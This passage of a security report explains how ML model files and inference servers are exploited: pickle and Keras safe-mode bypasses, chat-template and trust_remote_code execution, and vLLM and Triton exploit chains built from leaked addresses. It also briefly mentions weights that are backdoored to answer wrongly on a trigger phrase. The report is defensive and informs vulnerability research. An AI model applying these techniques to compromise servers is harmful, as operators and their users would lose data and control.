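| `weights_only` | Allowlist | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

The restricted loaders stopped every malicious file, but they also blocked many useful models. PickleBall loaded 44 more harmless models than the `weights_only` mode, including 17 of the 18 flair models, none of which `weights_only` could load. But it loaded only 15 of the 51 models for YOLOv11, a library for recognizing objects in images, mostly because the others referred to the same code by inconsistent names. The `weights_only` mode blocked a much larger share of the harmless models in this test than the 15.4% of repositories in the popularity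 survey, probably because the researchers had chosen libraries that define their own model classes.

The catch rates depend heavily on what counts as malicious. Ali and Case examined the 37 files that ModelShield missed and found that 16 only print text, much like the "hello" example. Another four write harmless files, and one contains no attack at all. A tool that looks for harmful behaviour has nothing to detect in these files, but an allowlist blocks a *print* call as readily as a dangerous one. Some of the other misses came from real weaknesses in ModelShield. Four files targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux, and five needed software that the test machine lacked. ModelShield caught those five once the researchers installed the missing software.

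The collection is also biased in scanners' favour, because 82 of the 84 malicious files came from earlier scanning projects. Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. On the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in 2026, PickleScan's catch rate fell from 94% to 56% and ModelScan's from 89% to 29%, while ModelAudit still caught 93%. ModelShield's perfect score on these models is weak evidence of how well it works, because Ali and Case had used it to find them.

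False alarms are a bigger problem on a real site than in the test, because nearly all uploads are harmless. Ali and Case checked 10,000 of the models with all the scanners that inspect files without running them. Together the scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. A reviewer would have had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

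Scanners miss malicious files for several reasons. A denylist can't include every function that could do harm, because Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, some of which call others. Some scanners can't unpack every archive format that a framework can open. A scanner may also stop reading earlier than the framework does, or crash on a file that the framework accepts. Scanners also raise false alarms, because harmless models use some of the functions on the denylists.

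Allowlists don't have to anticipate every attack, but they can permit more than models need. The tested models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing the meaning of texts, imported only five different items, while PickleBall's list for that library permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis worked.

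PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce the list for a library, a step it repeats only when the library changes, and it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds for every model.

### Safetensors

In September 2022, Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a file format that has no instructions for calling functions. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header. The header is in JSON, a text format for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers follow as raw bytes.

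Suppose a file holds one tensor named "weight", with two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the data takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header could be:

```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

This header is 62 bytes long, so the whole file takes 8 + 62 + 24 = 94 bytes without padding. The two offsets mean that the tensor starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 24. A loader can check that this range matches the shape and number type, then read the values directly. If someone named the tensor "print" instead of "weight", the loader would read a tensor with an odd name and not call any function.

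The safetensors format limits a file's header to 100 megabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), so a false header length can't make a loader reserve unlimited memory. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team to use the format in PyTorch itself.

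Safetensors stops an attacker from choosing a function for the loader to call. A programming mistake in a safetensors loader could still cause other problems, although Kellas and colleagues cite independent security audits of the format. The weights can still make a model behave badly, for example if someone trained it to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears.

Old pickle files often remain available after a model is converted to safetensors. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and anyone whose software loads the pickle copy gets no benefit from the safer one. New pickle files also keep appearing. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found modified versions with an added pickle file that stored the training settings.

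A safetensors file also doesn't describe how to compute with the weights, so the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else (Thoemmes, 2024, *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats*). For many models, the software already contains the architecture, but others come with their own Python files, which run on the user's machine if the user agrees to trust them (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*).

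## Code execution from Keras files, model settings and chat templates

A safetensors file can't call a function, but a program that loads one also needs a description of the model's layers and how they connect. Developers often store this description as plain text, in a format such as JSON. To rebuild the model, the loader turns names in the text into Python classes and functions. If it accepts any name, an attacker can do much the same damage as with pickle.

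### How Keras rebuilds a model from names

A Keras model file, with the extension *.keras*, is a ZIP archive. It holds the weights and a JSON file, *config.json*, that describes the layers. A shortened entry for an ordinary layer with four outputs might read:

```
{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 4}}
```

The Keras loader imports the module, looks up the class, and creates a layer with the settings under "config". The security company JFrog explains in *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* that Keras also runs some layers while connecting them. A function named in the file can therefore run before anyone uses the model to make a prediction.

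A Lambda layer lets developers add their own Python function to a model, for example one that doubles every number it receives. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the instructions that Python's interpreter runs, so a stranger's Lambda layer can contain any program. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) warned that an attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2024-3660, by adding such a layer to a popular model and redistributing it.

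Keras 2.13 had already introduced a safe mode, which is on by default and stops with an error if a *.keras* file contains a Lambda layer with bytecode. Earlier versions have no such check, and safe mode did not at first cover models in older file formats.

Google, which develops TensorFlow, told the CERT Coordination Center that the documentation already covered the risk and that this was not a vulnerability. The centre published a CVE anyway, to give users a clear reason to update.

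### Bypasses and fixes, 2025 to 2026

Safe mode looked for bytecode in Lambda layers. Over the next two years, researchers found several ways to run code that this check missed.

| Flaw | What safe mode missed | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Functions from any Python module | 3.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | Keras's own function for downloading files | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras's own function for turning safe mode off | 3.11.0 |
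| CVE-2025-9905 | Lambda layers in older HDF5 files | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | Pickle inside a layer's settings | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | A TensorFlow model stored outside the file | 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | Lambda layers when the program had not set the mode | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) reported the first in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They found in Keras's source code that *config.json* could name a function from any module on the machine, including functions that start other programs. The loader accepted the function as if it were a layer and called it. Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, limited imports to Keras's own packages. GitLab's public record, *Keras arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (2025), followed a week later.

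Keras's own packages also contain functions that attackers can misuse. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog found one that downloads a file from any address and saves it in any folder. An attacker who can overwrite files this way can often run code, according to OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025). Digregorio and colleagues independently found the same function and another that turns safe mode off. A malicious file could use the second function to turn safe mode off, then load a Lambda layer containing bytecode. In response, Keras's developers made it accept only objects of a type that Keras itself saves, and blocked several internal functions by name.

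Keras 3.11.0 fixed those two flaws but introduced another. Keras has a layer that wraps a PyTorch module, and the layer stored the module as a pickle, encoded as text inside *config.json*. *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025), by the security company HiddenLayer, shows that Keras then loaded the pickle with PyTorch's restricted mode explicitly turned off, so the safer default in PyTorch 2.6 made no difference. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and Keras's developers published a fix two weeks later. HiddenLayer gave it a CVSS score of 9.8, while the download flaw got 8.8. As with the two PyTorch flaws, the scorers disagreed about whether loading a file counts as an action by the user.

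CVE-2025-9905 took no ingenuity to exploit. Keras let users request safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format, which have the extension *.h5*, but it never passed the setting to the code that loads them and gave no warning. According to the flaw's entry in OSV, the person who reported it asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting.

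Google's security team declined to fix the problem, telling Digregorio and colleagues that it no longer regarded safe mode as "a security boundary" and that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python. Keras's maintainers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format.

The 2026 flaw in Lambda layers is a small logic error. Keras treated safe mode as off when it was unset, according to OSV's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026). The usual function for loading a file sets the mode, so the flaw matters to programs that rebuild layers directly from their settings. The PyTorch wrapper had a similar flaw. OSV's *Keras* (2026) lists 3.15.0 as a fixed version but also describes it as vulnerable, so it is safest to turn safe mode on explicitly.

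Safe mode also doesn't cover everything a loader reads. One text-processing layer could load its vocabulary from a local file or a web address, which made server-side request forgery possible. Weights in HDF5 format could refer to other files on the disk, and Keras would read those files as if they were weights. Someone with access to the model's outputs might then recover the files' contents. Another crafted file, only a few hundred kilobytes in size, declared a table of 50 million rows by 50 million columns. At four bytes per number, the table would need 10 petabytes of memory, so the loading program crashed.

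GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one entry for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026, excluding duplicates. The rise may only mean that more people are looking for vulnerabilities. Many users will not have the fixes. After the release of Keras 3.9, Digregorio and colleagues found that people were still downloading 2.x versions from 2023 more often than most 3.x versions.

### TensorFlow models as programs

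CVE-2026-1462 involves a Keras layer that loads models saved in TensorFlow's SavedModel format. A *.keras* file could point to an attacker's SavedModel stored elsewhere, and Keras would load it even in safe mode. The attacker's code then ran when the model made a prediction, according to OSV's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability* (2026). Keras fixed this by making the layer raise an error unless the user has turned safe mode off, according to the release notes in *pypi Keras 3.13.2*.

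A SavedModel stores its computation as a graph, which lists operations and the connections between them. Most operations do arithmetic, but TensorFlow also has some that read and write files. A harmless graph could classify a photograph and return the contents of a text file as a second output.

TensorAbuse, an attack devised by Zhu and colleagues, uses TensorFlow's legitimate functions to access files and the network during inference, when a model is making predictions. It doesn't need pickle or Python bytecode, and there is no programming mistake to fix. A check that runs only while a model loads would miss the attack, which is one reason Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, also monitor models during inference.

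TensorFlow's developers accept this as a consequence of the design. They write in their security policy that models are practically programs and warn that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". The CERT Coordination Center doubted that everyone who downloads models understands this. Many people may assume that a pretrained model only computes predictions and would never do something like contact a network.

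The policy is accurate, but the name "safe mode" gives users the opposite impression. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. They showed participants short programs and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
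|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Keras's safe mode reassured participants more than PyTorch's `weights_only` did, although it allows a file to describe a whole model, which creates more room for bugs in the loader. The name may be part of the reason, and participants may also have disliked having to get the model's code separately, as the PyTorch option requires. The figures are only a rough guide because the sample was small and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts.

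### Names in metadata

Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, has had the same problem as Keras. It also uses JSON, and it asks users to approve unfamiliar types before it loads them. Digregorio and colleagues found two flaws in which Skops checked one name and used another, so a user who approved something harmless could end up loading something dangerous. Version 0.12.0 fixes both.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar weakness in three libraries. NeMo is NVIDIA's framework for building AI models, Uni2TS supports Salesforce's forecasting models, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, processes images. All three used Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. One of Hydra's functions takes a name and some settings and creates the corresponding object. The libraries' developers needed it only to create objects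 from their own classes, but it accepts the name of anything Python can call. Unit 42's published examples use it to print "Hello world".

NeMo took the names from a settings file packed with the weights. NeMo's archives can also contain pickle, but PyTorch's allowlist should have stopped an attack that used it. Uni2TS loads only safetensors weights and took the names from a separate JSON file in the same repository. FlexTok could read them from the safetensors file itself, whose header can hold free text. The safetensors loader correctly treated that text as data, but FlexTok then passed it to Hydra.

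Unit 42 reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025. FlexTok's developers changed their code in June, and Salesforce released a fix on 31 July for the flaw later numbered CVE-2026-22584. NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23304 in NeMo 2.3.2. All three fixes use allowlists. NeMo checks the object's name, then imports the object and checks what it is, because a name that begins with a trusted package can still refer to a function from outside that package.

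The flaw in NeMo had existed since at least 2020, and Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format in January 2026. Even so, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used any of the three flaws by December 2025. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product that looks for such files. It also counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. It is unknown how many of those libraries pass names from an untrusted file to Hydra.

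### Chat templates

A chat template converts a list of chat messages into the single continuous text that a language model works on, and adds markers that identify the speaker of each message. The markers differ between models, so model files often include their own template.

Many templates use Jinja2, a template language for Python. Jinja2 can fill in blanks and evaluate expressions, so `{{ 2+2 }}` in a template becomes "4" in the finished text. In Jinja2's ordinary mode, an expression can also reach Python's internal objects and, through them, functions that run commands. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks this kind of access.

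SGLang rendered some templates without the sandbox. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in April 2026. An attacker can put a malicious template in a GGUF file, which holds a model's weights and metadata. If an operator loads that model and the inference server uses the template to answer a request, even one from an innocent user, the attacker's Python code can run with the server's privileges.

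When the CERT Coordination Center published the flaw, it had received no reply or patch from SGLang's developers. It recommends rendering templates in Jinja2's sandboxed mode. Operators who cannot confirm that their version uses this mode should load GGUF files only from sources they trust.

The same kind of mistake had already caused a critical flaw in 2024 in llama_cpp_python, a Python package for running GGUF models. Its developers have since patched the flaw. vLLM's developers fixed a less severe template problem in late 2025.

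### Permission to run a model's own code

Some models need code that existing libraries don't contain, such as code for a new kind of layer or a new way to represent the order of words. Their designers can put this code in Python files next to the weights in the repository, which is far easier than having every user write it from a description.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to True. It then downloads and imports the Python files, which can do anything the user's account can do. PyTorch Hub, a system for loading models from GitHub, has a similar option, `trust_repo`. A user who turns on either option is trusting the model's author, much as they would trust the author of a program they install.

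Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could exploit that trust. The attacker could publish a copy of a well-known model with harmful code added, take over the account of a respected developer, or change the files on their way to the user. Someone who reads the code before trusting it may still be at risk, because a later download can contain a different version. Pinning the model to a particular revision avoids this.

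The researchers also read 612 online discussions of the two options, mostly issues and proposed code changes on GitHub. Some developers believed that turning the option on only let the library read a model's metadata. Others understood the danger and tried to avoid it, for example by copying a model's files and editing them by hand. Many of the complaints were about practical problems, such as models failing to load or a cloud service not allowing the option.

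### Risky code and malicious code

Siddiq and colleagues counted 46,097 repositories with custom loading code across five platforms, a total they describe as about 45,000. They counted a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or contained Python files with certain names, so some of these models may load without the custom code.

The team then identified the Python files that could run during loading by following every function call from the files that a loader opens first. This reduced 128,487 files to 67,009. They scanned these files for insecure code with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, and for known signs of malware with YARA. The last four columns give the share of repositories with at least one alert.

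| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Share of platform | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |

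Most of the alerts are weak evidence of danger. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts were for *assert* statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions. More than 98% of CodeQL's were for comparing secrets in a way that might reveal them through timing. Many of these are probably false alarms, because code for language models has many variables with "token" in their names, and in other software "token" often means a password.

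Semgrep's results are more relevant to taking over a host. About a third of its alerts on Hugging Face were for pickle in PyTorch code, and about a tenth were for *eval*, a Python function that runs text as code. But these alerts are for risky coding habits, which attackers can't always exploit. For example, a model's author may use *eval* on a line from their own settings file, which is dangerous only if an attacker can change that line.

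None of this shows that the repositories are malicious. Even YARA, which is meant to find malware, mostly reported harmless features. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a 3D drawing file format, and others were for text associated with virtual machines. The researchers also tried four scanners that look for malicious content in model files, which found nothing in the code that runs on loading. Ali and Case, by contrast, counted a model as malicious only after confirming that it was.

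The platforms do little to contain harmful code that someone uploads. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning, and none isolated custom code while it ran. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution by hand, which is feasible for 16 repositories but not for two million.

### Consent built into the software

An option like `trust_remote_code` protects users only if the software lets them set it. Xinference, an inference server, set it to True in six places in its code regardless of what the operator wanted, a flaw that vuln.today lists as CVE-2026-76841. Anyone with permission to launch models could register one whose settings named a Python file, and Xinference would import and run that file on the server. An administrator who let colleagues choose models might not have realised that this also let them run any program. Version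 2.12.0 fixes the flaw, and vuln.today lists no known public exploit.

An earlier Xinference flaw, CVE-2026-61539, could be exploited with a prompt instead of a malicious file. When a language model calls a tool, such as a calculator, it outputs the call as text. Xinference passed that text to *eval*, so an attacker who could steer the model's output with a prompt could run commands on the host. Xinference's default installation doesn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could try this. Version 2.7.0 fixes the flaw.

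## Requests that give control of vLLM and NVIDIA Triton servers

Attacks on vLLM and NVIDIA Triton, two widely used inference servers, have had to combine several programming mistakes, while the Xinference attack needed only one, the passing of model output to *eval*. Both attacks start with an error message that contains something the server should have kept private. The message does no damage by itself, but it lets the attacker exploit a second flaw. The attacker only has to send requests to the server, without getting a malicious model file onto it.

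### How an invalid image revealed a memory address

The vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778, affects versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. When a user sends an image, vLLM wraps the bytes in a file-like Python object and passes it to the Python Imaging Library (PIL). If PIL can't recognise the format, it raises an error that includes a description of the object.

Python's standard description of such an object gives its type and its address in memory, for example:

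```
<_io.BytesIO object at 0x7f3a5c001b80>
```

The characters after "0x" are the address, in hexadecimal, of an object on the server's heap. vLLM returned the whole message to the user, including this address. In a private log, the address would have been harmless and perhaps useful.

To redirect a program, an attacker usually needs the address of some useful code, such as the functions in the C library that most Linux programs load. The heap address is a good clue because the distance between the two varies little. As noted earlier, the leak cut the guesses from about 4 billion to about eight, a reduction in bits of

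log₂ 4,000,000,000 − log₂ 8 ≈ 32 − 3 = 29

One error message therefore supplied 29 of the 32 unknown bits, making the search about 500 million times smaller.

If a wrong guess crashes the server, the attacker can send another invalid image after it restarts to get the new heap address, so each attempt has about a one in eight chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

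1 − (7/8)ᵏ

An attacker has a 66% chance of succeeding within eight attempts and an 88% chance within 16, assuming that the server restarts each time and the rest of the attack always works. Without the leak, an attacker making one attempt per second would need about 136 years on average.

*The Illusion of Randomness* measured 28 bits of randomness on Linux, or 19 for large libraries on newer kernels, so the starting figure of 4 billion is probably too high. Even with 19 bits, or about 524,000 positions, the attacker would have to crash the server hundreds of thousands of times, and an operator would almost certainly notice.

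### How a video overflowed its buffer

The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used collection of media decoders. vLLM used OpenCV to decode videos, and OpenCV came with its own copy of FFmpeg. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) describes a heap overflow in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that video files can use for their frames.

Image formats often store brightness separately from colour. People are less sensitive to fine detail in colour, so a file can save space by storing colour at half the width and half the height. If an image is *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, and each value takes one byte, the brightness values need *WH* bytes. Each of the two sets of colour values needs only

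(*W*/2) × (*H*/2) = *WH*/4

bytes. The decoder reserves a separate area of memory, called a buffer, for each set.

A JPEG2000 file can also specify which set of values belongs in which buffer. As OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains, the decoder followed these instructions without checking the sizes. A crafted file could therefore make it write the brightness values into a colour buffer, running past the end by

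*WH* − *WH*/4 = ¾*WH*

bytes. In OSV's example, a frame measures 150 by 64 pixels. The decoder writes 9,600 bytes into a buffer of 2,400, and the other 7,200 overwrite whatever comes next. A larger frame causes a longer overrun, so the attacker can choose how far it reaches. As with the BMP palette overflow of 2017, the decoder relied on information in the file that it should have checked.

The memory after the buffer may contain the address of a function that the program will call later, for example to release the buffer. If the attacker replaces this address with that of a suitable function in the C library, the server will run the attacker's command instead. To do this, the attacker has to know where the C library is in memory, which the error message helps reveal.

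A complete attack therefore needs at least two requests. The first contains an invalid image, and the server's response includes the heap address. The second contains a link to a video, which vLLM downloads and decodes.

The FFmpeg flaw had been public since 9 September 2025, nearly five months before the vLLM advisory. Updating the host's own copy of FFmpeg would not have protected an operator, because OpenCV used its bundled copy. OSV's entry also lists a separate JPEG2000 library as affected, but Red Hat states that the attack depends on the FFmpeg flaw.

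### Which vLLM servers were vulnerable

The full attack works only if the server runs a model that accepts video, according to OSV. A server for text models never passes a user's file to the video decoder. A server that accepts images but not video could presumably still reveal a heap address, but the attacker would need a different memory bug to use it.

This condition makes the "millions" in OX Security's title doubtful, because many servers don't run video models. The company, which sells security products, gives only one figure, more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month. One operator may download the same package many times, often automatically.

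A standard vLLM installation has no authentication, so anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could attack it. Setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because some routes work without the key. vLLM's security guide lists "/invocations", which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, as one of them. This route leads to the same inference functions as the protected ones, so an attacker could use it to send the video.

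The guide still listed the route as open in September 2026 and describes it as "particularly concerning". The January fix removed the known way to run code but left the route without authentication, so operators have to block it themselves, for example with the kind of reverse proxy that vLLM's developers recommend.

In an audit of vLLM's source code, the security company X41 found a way to use even the protected routes without the API key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) attributes this bypass to the way vLLM's web framework relied on the underlying web server. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0 as vulnerable, a range that includes every version with the video flaw. During the months when the video attack worked, an API key alone therefore did not protect any vLLM route that accepted video, although the key bypass became public only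 in June 2026.

### The fix and the replies it missed

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed both parts of the attack. The developers added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages and updated OpenCV to a release with a corrected decoder. OX Security suggested that anyone who couldn't update stop offering video models until they could. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in several products, listed no workaround that met its criteria for ease of use and stability.

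Some users of Red Hat's products had to wait longer for a fix. NVD's change history shows that Red Hat added its notices for version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server on 29 June 2026, almost five months after the flaw became public.

The fix did not clean every error message. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) describes five places, found by the security researcher Kai Aizen, where vLLM still returned the original text. The developers had applied the new cleaning function to requests in OpenAI's format, but vLLM also accepts other formats.

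| Date in 2026 | Change to vLLM's code |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Developers add the cleaning function for requests in OpenAI's format |
| 15 January | They add an interface for requests in Anthropic's format, without the function |
| 2 March | They add a way to count tokens in that format, with the same omission |
| 12 May | They reorganise the speech interface, which also returns uncleaned errors |
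| 26 May | All five places are still in the main version of the code |

The server has a central handler that cleans error messages, but it runs only when no other code has dealt with the error. The functions for Anthropic's format caught errors themselves and wrote their own replies. The live speech interface uses WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and its messages don't go through the handler.

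An attacker could therefore send an invalid image in Anthropic's format and get the same kind of heap address as before. But the decoder had been fixed, so the attacker would have needed another memory bug to take control of the server. vLLM has had other memory bugs, including one in its handling of tensors from users.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists 0.23.1rc0, a test release, as the first fixed version. Aizen recommended filtering every outgoing error message, which would protect new interfaces even if their developers forgot to call the cleaning function. The first omission came only six days after the original fix, which supports this advice.

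### How Triton disclosed the name of its internal memory

NVIDIA Triton runs models from many frameworks by passing each request to a backend, a component that handles one kind of model. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz studied the backend for models written in Python. Other backends depend on it, so an operator may be using it without choosing it.

The main parts of the Python backend are a C++ component that receives requests and a separate Python process that loads and runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write, which is faster than sending copies back and forth. On Linux, a process can open such a region by name, and the backend gives its region a name that ends in a long identifier.

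Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker sends a very large request, which exceeds the backend's limit on shared memory. Triton returns an error message that includes the full name of the internal region.
2. The attacker gives this name to one of Triton's public interfaces. The interface lets users register shared memory of their own, so that Triton can read inputs from it and write outputs to it. Triton doesn't check whether the named region belongs to the user or to the backend.
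3. The attacker sends ordinary inference requests that use the registered region for input or output. This lets the attacker read and change the backend's private data.
4. The attacker changes data that the backend uses to manage its memory, or inserts false messages between its two parts, to gain control of the server.

Wiz did not publish the details of the last step. The first three steps use Triton's normal functions, and the registration interface is a documented way to avoid sending large inputs over the network. The flaw was that Triton accepted any name, so the internal region was safe only while outsiders did not know its name.

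The attacker needs no login but must be able to reach both the inference functions and the registration interface. Blocking outside access to the registration interface should therefore also stop the attack as Wiz describes it. An attacker who takes over the server could steal models, read users' data, change the models' answers or move on to other machines in the same network.

### Triton at the Pwn2Own contest

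Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025. The same day, its researchers tried to take over Triton at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, but could not get their attack working in time, according to the organizer's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day One Results* (2025). They may have been using the same flaws.

A different team succeeded the next day. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day Two Results* (2025) records that Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure won $30,000 for combining four bugs to take control of Triton. One of the bugs they reported was also an information leak in an error message from the code that manages shared memory. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could combine it with other flaws to run code as root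 without logging in.

The contest also produced evidence about the step that Wiz withheld. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a crafted internal message that made Triton write outside its reserved memory. Wiz mentions internal messages as one of two routes to code execution. It is unclear how many of the same bugs the two teams found, but the contest makes Wiz's claim that an attacker could take over the whole server much more credible.

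NVIDIA already knew about most of the bugs that contestants used against Triton at Pwn2Own Berlin. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin Zero Days nicht nur für KI* reports that eight of the nine attempts on Triton succeeded, but only one used a bug new to the company. In another attempt, Sina Kheirkhah used a bug that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched. The high success rate suggests that attackers could have found such bugs too, although the contestants were experts who had time to prepare.

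### NVIDIA's account and later fixes

NVIDIA published its advisory and fixes on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz's report. It assigned CVE numbers to the three vulnerabilities in the chain and fixed them in Triton 25.07. Wiz advised operators to update both Triton and the Python backend.

| CVE | NVIDIA's description | Possible effect according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | A very large request exceeds the shared memory limit | Disclosure of information |
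| CVE-2025-23334 | A request causes a read outside reserved memory | Disclosure of information |
| CVE-2025-23319 | A request causes a write outside reserved memory | Remote code execution, denial of service, changed data or disclosure of information |

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 4 August describes each flaw separately and advises operators to install the latest release and consult a guide to secure deployment. An operator who read only the first description would have had little reason to connect a memory limit with a server takeover. When asked, NVIDIA's spokesperson added nothing to the bulletin, according to Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025).

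Wiz's Nir Ohfeld told the publication that version 25.07 fixed the entire chain, but six weeks later NVIDIA disclosed a very similar problem. Its *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 16 September describes an attacker who identifies, accesses and corrupts the Python backend's shared memory. NVIDIA listed denial of service as the worst result. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-23329 and lists 25.08 as the fixed version.

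The September flaw may be a new way to reach the same memory, or the August fix may have missed a case, as happened with vLLM. NVIDIA's short description fits either explanation. Either way, upgrading to 25.07 is no longer enough, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists newer flaws in Triton versions before 26.05.

### What each leak was worth to an attacker

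vLLM's error message gave an approximate location, while Triton's gave an exact name. The identifier in Wiz's example has the standard format for one generated at random, in which 122 of the 128 bits can vary. If Triton did generate it that way, there were

2¹²² ≈ 5.3 × 10³⁶

possible names, far too many for anyone to guess.

| | vLLM | Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the error | Address of an object on the heap | Name of the backend's shared memory |
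| Possibilities before the leak | About 4 billion (32 bits) | About 5.3 × 10³⁶ (122 bits) |
| Possibilities after the leak | About eight (3 bits) | One (0 bits) |
| What the attacker does with it | Estimates where the C library is | Registers the region as their own |
| Second flaw | Overflow in the JPEG2000 decoder | No check on who owns the region |
| Condition | The server runs a video model | The server uses the Python backend |

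The name of Triton's region was much harder to guess than vLLM's randomized addresses, but Triton depended more on its secret. Address randomization is a second line of defence, which matters only if a program already has a memory bug. The region's name was in effect a password, and an attacker who had it could use the region immediately. A longer name would not have helped, because an error message revealed it. Removing the name from that message would still have left the region open to anyone who learned it some other way. A check on who owned the region would have made the leak almost harmless.

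CVSS scores are a poor guide to how much a leak is worth. The later vLLM flaw, which revealed the same kind of heap address through Anthropic's format, scored 5.3. The leak of Triton's region name scored 7.5, according to a listing by the security company Intruder. For both, the ease of the attack contributes about 3.89 to the score, as in the earlier calculation. The difference comes from the scorers' judgement of how much confidential information the attacker gains:

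- vLLM, low loss of confidentiality: 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 5.3
- Triton, high loss of confidentiality: 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 7.5

Neither calculation includes what the attacker can do next with the information. The original vLLM flaw scored 9.8 because its scorers rated the whole attack, including the FFmpeg overflow. An operator who sorts flaws by score could therefore put one leak at the top of the list and a nearly identical leak near the bottom.

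Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23319* gives Triton's out-of-bounds write a score of 8.1, lower than vLLM's 9.8 only because the Triton attack is rated as complex. That rating may reflect the work needed for the last step, but the vLLM attack also requires a precise overwrite and, on average, several guesses.

### Evidence of real attacks

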